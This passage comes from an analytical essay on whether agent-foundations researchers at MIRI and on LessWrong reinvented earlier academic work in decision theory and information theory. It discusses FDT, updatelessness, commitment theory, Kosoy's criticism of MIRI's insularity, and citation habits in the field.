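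The coin shows the difference. Suppose someone stores the results of 100 flips, and other people will ask about one half or the other. If she encodes the halves separately, she needs about 38.3 bits for each on average, or 76.7 in total. If she compresses them into a single file, she needs only 74.9, but anyone who asks about one half has to read the whole file. If she instead keeps information about the bias in one place, at 2.7 bits, and the remaining details of each half in two others, at 36.1 bits each, the total is still 74.9. Someone who asks about one half now reads only 38.8 bits, which is half a bit more than the minimum. This is the same half bit by which each half fell short of the redundancy condition. (These figures are averages, and she could approach them only by encoding the results of many coins together.)

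With only two questions, this arrangement closely resembles one that Robert Gray and Wyner analysed in 1974. In their version, a sender transmits one shared message to two receivers and a private message to each. Wyner's measure of common information is the length of the shortest shared message that keeps the total length of all three messages at its minimum. Condensation is more general because it allows many questions and many overlapping pieces.

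Eisenstat's theory, condensation, also addresses part of the 2023 criticism about representation, because it specifies which information a reasoner should keep together. But it still depends on a starting description, since the best arrangement depends on which questions people are likely to ask. Wentworth and Lorell's work has a similar dependence, because their agents have to agree on how to divide up their observations.

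## Does it help to say that the field asked different questions?

Wentworth and Lorell's question about translating between two models seems to have been new, although the two conditions they used to answer it were not. Defenders of agent foundations make a similar case for the field as a whole, granting that its researchers used some familiar ideas but saying that they asked questions academics hadn't. They have argued this most fully about decision theory.

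### Understanding a system before building it

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, says its researchers studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination show that people don't yet understand what good reasoning is, not because they wanted to install the right theory in an AI system or feared that somebody would install CDT. Someone who didn't know probability theory could still build a machine that reasons about probabilities, much as evolution produced people. But she would have trouble telling in advance which designs were promising, or working out why one failed. Soares makes the same point about rocket engineers, whose daily work looks nothing like discovering the law of gravitation but is much easier if they know the law.

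This defence works well for the agent that takes a 5-dollar bill and leaves a 10-dollar bill on the table. Philosophers and MIRI's researchers would agree that the choice is irrational. The researchers wanted to know how a program that reasons correctly from its own source code could end up making that choice, which a definition of "rational" doesn't explain. The defence works less well for counterfactual mugging, where people disagree about what the agent should do.

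The safety researcher Paul Christiano offers an explanation for that kind of disagreement in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript of material cut from a 2019 podcast interview. He separates two disputes. The first is between causal and evidential reasoning, where he sees no great divide between philosophers and safety researchers because both groups are split. The second is about whether to be updateless, and he thinks much of that dispute is about words.

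Christiano discusses Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts, with near-perfect accuracy, that she will pay him 1,000 dollars on arrival. Once she is standing at the cash machine, paying gains her nothing. Christiano thinks most causal decision theorists would say that keeping the money is the right act, but also that she should become the kind of person who pays, if she can. He also expects them to agree that building an AI that follows causal decision theory would have bad consequences. The remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "right" and which questions are interesting.

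Christiano makes one exception. At the cash machine, he would consider the possibility that he exists only in the mind of a driver who is imagining what he would do. If so, deciding to pay might get him rescued. Whether an imagined person could have experiences is a question about the world, so even on his account the dispute isn't entirely verbal.

### Rational, worth building, or likely to appear

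Using a distinction credited to Elliott Thornley, the critic who debated Dai in 2024 divided the subject into three questions: whether it is rational to be updateless, whether people should build an updateless AI, and whether some advanced AIs will commit themselves to being updateless. The critic expected the answers to differ.

The answers can differ in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who faces the two boxes takes both. But if she is building a machine to play for her, and the predictor will examine the machine before filling the boxes, her design affects the prediction, so by causal decision theory she should build a machine that takes only the closed box. She can consistently say that she was rational to build a machine that will choose irrationally.

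The third question requires a forecast. A machine that follows CDT and can rewrite itself has a reason to start one-boxing, but only when the rewrite can influence the prediction. Safety researchers call the result "son of CDT". If a predictor scans the machine on Monday and the machine rewrites itself on Tuesday, the machine will still take both boxes in a game based on Monday's scan, whereas one that had always followed FDT would take one box. Advanced AIs might therefore become updateless in some respects, whether or not anyone should have built them that way.

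Moral philosophers make a related distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. For example, a utilitarian judges acts by their consequences, but may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) applies this distinction to FDT. If CDT is a criterion and FDT is a procedure, both could be correct. MacAskill, who rejects FDT, complained that it was therefore odd for Yudkowsky and Soares to compare the two as rivals.

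The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who has written academic papers on FDT, says in a comment on a recent essay by Elias Schmied that CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT identifies the rational algorithm for making decisions. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act, and he sees a similar conflict in the debate between utilitarians who judge acts and those who judge rules. He adds that FDT evaluates what Leonard Savage would have called the one "grand" decision, a plan for every contingency. So even if FDT and CDT answer different questions, FDT's question isn't new.

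### Schmied's theory of commitment

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes taking updateless work out of decision theory. He starts with blackmail by a good predictor, where everyone agrees that the victim would benefit from committing beforehand to refuse. He suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Decision theory would then cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

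He tests the idea on a version of MacAskill's main objection to FDT. In MacAskill's original, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the player to take the right-hand box, and such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. Let D be how bad the player considers burning to death, measured in dollars. Judged *ex ante*, a policy of taking the left-hand box even when it contains a bomb has an expected cost of

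10^−24 × D

because the bomb is there only if the predictor makes a mistake. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The first policy is better if D is less than 10^26 dollars, and in that case FDT tells the player to take the bomb. MacAskill objects that someone who is certain what each option will bring should simply take the best one.

On Schmied's account, the player can agree with MacAskill that taking the bomb is irrational. She takes it anyway, out of loyalty to the self who made the commitment. Schmied thinks this is easier to accept than FDT's claim that she is choosing rationally, though both views recommend taking the bomb.

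However, the proposal strengthens the charge of reinvention. Schmied points out that philosophers already study commitment under the name "binding", and Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to taking one box before the prediction should do so. Schmied also names Meacham's cohesive decision theory as the academic theory closest to FDT. As far as he can tell, the two make the same recommendations once it is settled how to reason about counterfactuals, and his main complaint is that Meacham also calls such choices rational. The new name would therefore stop updateless theories competing with CDT, but it would put them in a field where Meacham had already stated the central rule.

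The proposal also covers only part of FDT. Schmied treats questions about what would follow from a choice as belonging to decision theory, so FDT's way of answering them would still compete with CDT and EDT. This is the part of FDT that the older academic theories lack.

One reader doubted that the commitment does everything Schmied wants. Someone who commits herself today has a reason to disregard what she learns later, but by her present standards she has no reason to disregard what she already knows. Schmied answers a similar worry by saying that nobody has been predicting people accurately enough before they commit for the difference to matter. That is plausible for people but less so for software, since someone may have copied an earlier version and tested it thousands of times. Schmied himself thinks the proposal ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions, such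 as whether a choice can change the past.

### Were the questions really different?

Using a formula for a new purpose doesn't make it a new formula. Mary Tai's model for measuring blood sugar was the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers had already used. Someone who defends a formal result by its purpose has to show that the purpose led to different mathematics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also presented FDT as a normative principle for action, which makes it hard to say that it answered a separate question. They claimed that agents who follow it get more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, and more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion problem. Schwarz naturally read it as a proposed replacement for the standard theories. Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, explains that they wrote the paper for mainstream philosophers and left out many interesting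 details because they wanted to begin closing the gap between the two groups. This was a reasonable aim, but philosophers were bound to compare the paper with what they had already published.

Bensinger has also rejected the idea that the questions differ. In 2019, a sceptic argued that philosophers seek a criterion of rightness while safety researchers seek a procedure to put into a machine. Bensinger replied that people around MIRI care mainly about the criterion. He argued that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain and an AI, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He placed MIRI's work in the "success-first" tradition that Greene traces through Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham. If he is right, the theory's supposed precedents addressed the same question, so the field can't defend its originality by saying that it asked a different one.

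People who ask only what to build may still disagree. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem never sees the machine and relies on a scan of its designer from the day before. If the designer follows CDT, she builds a machine that takes both boxes, because she reasons that the prediction is already fixed and that this machine will win $1,000 more. If she follows FDT, she builds a machine that takes one box, because an accurate scan would have revealed which design she was going to choose. Christiano's expectation that everyone would agree about which machine to build therefore holds only when the design can influence the prediction. The sceptic who argued with Bensinger had also expected the theories to agree about design, but became less sure after considering agents that cooperate without affecting each other.

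The builder's question was not new either. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a standard for a designer choosing a program for a given machine, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to decide which program to become. Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents theories and a scientist who tests how well they work. Soares and Fallenstein could fairly say that these authors had left part of the question open, but not that they had never asked it.

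Garrabrant offers a better defence in the exchange that Bensinger published. He thinks LessWrong's writers find it obvious that "I am an algorithm" and not a physical object, while most decision theorists haven't considered this view. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, wondered whether the view might amount to evaluating policies instead of acts. Demski said it did not, because someone might think of herself as controlling all her copies at once and still evaluate one act at a time. She could get Newcomb's problem right but be confused when the boxes are transparent, because the predictor then responds to what she would do if she saw the million.

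Garrabrant's claim is about the theory's subject matter, so one can check it against the older theories. It also has a weakness, which MacAskill illustrates with two calculators. One, from a foreign country, reverses the signs an ordinary one would show, displaying a minus sign where the other has none and none where the other has a minus. They compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if the foreign convention is reversed. MacAskill concludes that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their symbols, and that FDT's advice is therefore indeterminate. A defender would need an account of when algorithms are the same that doesn't depend on interpretation, or a reason to prefer one interpretation.

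### Three tests for the defence

Whether a difference in purpose matters depends on the case, and three questions help to decide it.

- Did the researchers state their question at the time, or only after someone accused them of reinvention? In 2014, three years before the main paper on FDT, MIRI's agenda asked for a decision procedure that a program could follow, so the question was not an afterthought. But Yudkowsky and Soares also proposed FDT as an answer to the philosophers' question, and the defence doesn't excuse them from comparing it with the philosophers' answers.
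- Does the question change the mathematical object? Dai asked about a program instead of a person. The formula for ranking policies is still Meacham's, but Dai gave a new meaning to the supposition that the agent follows one, which is why he emphasizes the combination of the two ideas.
- Would the older result have answered part of the new question? Information theorists could have told Wentworth and Lorell when an exact natural latent exists, though not how much error to expect from an approximate one.

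A theory that asks a different question can reasonably give a different answer, so FDT's advice about blackmail isn't a mistake just because most philosophers would reject it. Different questions can also justify a different emphasis, as when MIRI chose to work on trust between agents instead of the resources that thinking uses. But they don't excuse leaving out an equivalent result, because readers need to know about the equivalence whatever the author's purpose was. Wentworth and Lorell's question about translation doesn't explain why they left out Gács, Körner and Wyner. Garrabrant also had his own questions when he introduced Cartesian frames, but he told his readers that the frames were Chu spaces.

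## What do the cases show about how the field works?

Garrabrant, Wentworth and Lorell all posted their ideas on LessWrong, but only Garrabrant credited his precedent. Publishing on a forum therefore can't be the only reason researchers in the field missed precedents.

### Why the precedents went unnoticed

Referees would probably have caught some of these cases. A writer can publish a forum post without anyone asking whether she has read the most important earlier work. Open Philanthropy's reviewers named literature that MIRI's researchers had missed, and Schwarz named Fisher and Gauthier when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT). Schwarz normally keeps his referee reports private, but he made this one public because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory was struggling to win over philosophers. Most people who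 post on LessWrong never get such a report. But referees miss things too, as Tai's did. A machine learning specialist who refereed *Natural Latents* might never have heard of Gács and Körner.

Training also matters, because the disputed ideas touch on logic, economics, statistics, information theory and philosophy, and few people know the literature of all five. In his late 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth accused most AI safety researchers of choosing easy problems over important ones. He wanted recruits with the technical background of a physics PhD. In a comment below the essay, he explained that people usually make progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there. According to another comment, people can learn most of what they need by studying alone. This kind of broad education might lead someone to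 use information theory to look for a natural latent, but they could easily finish it without learning what Gács and Körner did in 1973.

She would also need the right words to search for. In 2009 Dai had no reason to look up "resolute choice", and nobody who knew McClennen's work would have searched for "updateless". Philosophers have the same difficulty finding one another's work. Meacham renamed his theory between draft and publication and presented it in a paper about binding. Greene's label "success-first", which groups Meacham with Gauthier and McClennen, dates only from 2018. A new name does little harm if the author also gives the old one, as Garrabrant did.

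Distrust of academic philosophy can explain only some of the cases. Yudkowsky's reply to Muehlhauser in 2011 suggests that he didn't expect to learn much from philosophers. But that attitude wouldn't explain overlooking the work of Gács, Körner and Wyner, who were information theorists, or the additive-noise method for finding the direction of cause and effect, which machine learning researchers developed.

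Another difficulty, raised in a comment on Wentworth's essay, is that theorists of agency have no reliable way to find out whether they are getting closer to something useful. Where an engineer would learn from a machine that fails, a theorist who can't run the experiment can sometimes learn from earlier theorists' failures. MIRI's researchers, for example, might have foreseen the procrastination paradox from McGee's 1985 theorem. Ignoring older work therefore does more harm in this field than in one with plenty of experiments.

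### Hubris and the street light

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at ALTER and whose research MIRI used to fund, gave a blunter explanation. She credited MIRI with pioneering the field and making important progress, but complained of "insufficient engagement with prior research (due to hubris)", an echo chamber and poor organization. She hadn't felt comfortable saying so while on MIRI's payroll, though she stressed that nobody there had ever pressed her to keep quiet. When asked which research MIRI had neglected, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory.

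Kosoy named whole fields rather than a particular result that MIRI had repeated. Still, the 2016 reviews support her on the first two, since reviewers named uncited work on delayed feedback and on the complexity of proofs. It is harder to check whether hubris was the cause. Another participant cited those reviews as evidence that MIRI had a "not invented here" mindset, but the reviewers knew only what the papers had left out, not why. Kosoy knew MIRI from the inside, so she is a better witness to its attitudes, but she also has a stake because her own research programme is based on learning theory.

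She had made a similar complaint earlier, writing that MIRI had been very keen on logic and causal networks and had mostly ignored learning theory. Yudkowsky rejected this account. He said MIRI had looked under street lights because the light was better there, while others working on the problem blundered around in the dark until some bad solution met their vague standards. He said MIRI wanted to train people in areas with sharp formal criteria, where even a beginner could recognize a wrong answer and accept the correction. Another participant confirmed that this had been the explicit idea at the time.

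In his reply, Yudkowsky explains why MIRI favoured logic, but he doesn't mention any learning theory that MIRI used. His explanation also suggests how a careful group could miss precedents. Formal criteria can expose a wrong answer, but a valid proof of a known theorem satisfies them. Proving known theorems is a normal part of a student's training, but it becomes a problem if someone then presents the theorem as new.

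In comments that Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Soares gave a different reason for using logic. He thought advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be built on logic. But he expected any such system to face problems in which it could work out only a few of the consequences of the information it had, and he thought a theory of probability for reasoners in that position would help people design systems they could understand. This reason doesn't rule out learning theory, and one of the papers under review was about learning whose forecasts to trust. MIRI was therefore not ignoring the subject by then, although misreporting a known theorem fits Kosoy's phrase "insufficient engagement" well enough.

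Kosoy told Yudkowsky that looking under the street light had helped to define problems, including those with predictors and those about trusting a more intelligent successor, but that the solutions weren't there. She was also more hopeful than he was. She argued that in the past century mathematicians had repeatedly turned vague concepts into exact theories with little data to guide them, as in game theory and information theory, and that a theory of rational agents would continue that work. Researchers who share this view have good reason to study the earlier theories.

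Vanessa Kosoy's career counts against blaming the problem on a lack of academic training. In Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, she calls herself an autodidact. She took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then worked in the software industry, mostly on computer vision, but she still came to academic learning theory.

### Can a comment repair the fault?

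Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has defended the habit of publishing before reading all the earlier work. He argues that reading it all first is a poor use of a researcher's time, and that a reader who points out a precedent in the comments corrects the omission.

A rough calculation shows when he is likely to be right. Suppose an idea takes *w* weeks to work out, a thorough search for precedents takes *s* weeks, and the probability that the idea is already in print is *p*. Someone who skips the search spends *w* weeks. Someone who searches first spends, on average,

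*s* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

weeks, because finding the precedent saves her the work. Searching first is quicker only if *s* is less than *p* × *w*. If the idea takes two weeks and has an even chance of being old, the search has to take less than a week. But Wentworth and his collaborators have worked on natural abstractions since at least 2021. For a project that takes four years, even a one-in-ten chance of finding the main result in print would justify a search of more than four months. The calculation assumes that the search never fails and that ignorance costs the researcher only time. Byrnes's argument therefore works much better for a single post than for a research programme.

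Scientists relied on informal help long before there were forums. A comment on Wentworth's essay notes that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, and mentions Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann. In 1912 Einstein needed a geometry for his theory of gravity. Grossmann, a mathematician, found that Bernhard Riemann and his successors had already developed it, and the two published a joint paper the next year. Another comment credits LessWrong with turning the early stage of thinking into a group effort.

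The arrangement worked for Einstein because Grossmann could find the precedent and Einstein then used it. It has worked less reliably on LessWrong. Cartesian frames needed no repair. Dai was writing about the economists' absent-minded driver within weeks of posting updateless decision theory (UDT), but eight years passed before Soares and Levinstein's paper cited Meacham. After fifteen years, Dai was still arguing with a critic over resolute choice. He had assumed that Soares and Levinstein would tell him about any close precedent. If everyone in a community expects to hear about precedents from someone else, the community may never search for them.

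In the case of natural latents, Chan, Lang and Jenner drew the comparison with the information bottleneck in their 2023 review, but Wentworth and Lorell's paper still didn't mention it two years later. Readers of the paper will find the comparison only if they know to look for it in the review.

### How often other researchers repeat one another

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961) that in science, several people normally discover the same thing independently. He thought many discoveries that seem to have only one author are cases in which a rival stopped work on hearing the news. The pattern also holds for great scientists such as Lord Kelvin. Merton and Elinor Barber went through some 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found him reporting at least 32 discoveries that he later learned others had made too.

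So it isn't damning that Meacham and Dai arrived at the same formula within a few months of each other. But Merton's examples don't give a normal rate of rediscovery, and nobody has counted how many results in agent foundations are old, so we can't say whether the field does worse than others. Kelvin is also a useful model because he acknowledged the duplicates, which allowed Merton to count them.

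A precedent can also go unnoticed for years when two groups don't read each other's work. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One group had shown that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that blood flows less easily than normal in many people with Raynaud's. The two groups hardly ever cited each other, and apparently nobody had put the findings together and suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial later gave the idea some support. Swanson was looking for complementary findings rather than duplicated work, but a lack of contact between groups can hide both. Medical researchers missed the connection even though they had referees, academic posts and a huge index of published articles.

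Philosophers can also be slow to apply existing ideas. A LessWrong contributor, discussing how inefficiently theories develop, complained that philosophers had judged methods of forming beliefs by their reliability since the late 1960s but hadn't tried the same approach on methods of choosing acts until 2013. The contributor also thought that causal decision theorists had been slow to take up Pearl's graphs. The first example may be unfair. In 1986 Gauthier was already judging dispositions by how well people who have them can expect to do, so the contributor seems to have overlooked a precedent.

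### Signs of change by 2026

Some researchers have moved closer to academia. Kosoy is now a doctoral student in the mathematician Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and says that her doctoral research and her safety research are the same thing. In April 2025 she announced a paper on "infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory", which connects her theory with existing academic work on learning to make decisions. The reading list she uses with the people she mentors covers learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. Garrabrant first presented his work on factored sets in a talk and a paper of his own, and later collaborated on it with researchers in Amsterdam and Frankfurt.

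Citation seems to depend more on who is writing than on the year, though the examples are few. Two recent cases suggest that habits on the forum may be changing. A 2025 post on self-trusting programs included a request for references to the literature, and in 2026 Schmied named Meacham's as the academic theory closest to FDT. But *Natural Latents* and *Understanding Trust*, also from 2025, each leave out important precedents, and *Logical Induction* already had a long and fairly generous review of earlier work in 2016.

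Safety research as a whole has been moving away from universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work because they have more money and can move faster. The theorists have their own conference, ILIAD. One of its organizers has warned that some people around LessWrong are becoming more dismissive of mainstream safety research, and traces the attitude to MIRI's early circle.

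Kosoy would like the theorists to have more institutions, including conferences, university laboratories and perhaps journals. A journal would give authors referees, but if the referees all came from LessWrong, they might find the gaps in a proof and still not know that an information theorist had published the theorem in the 1970s.
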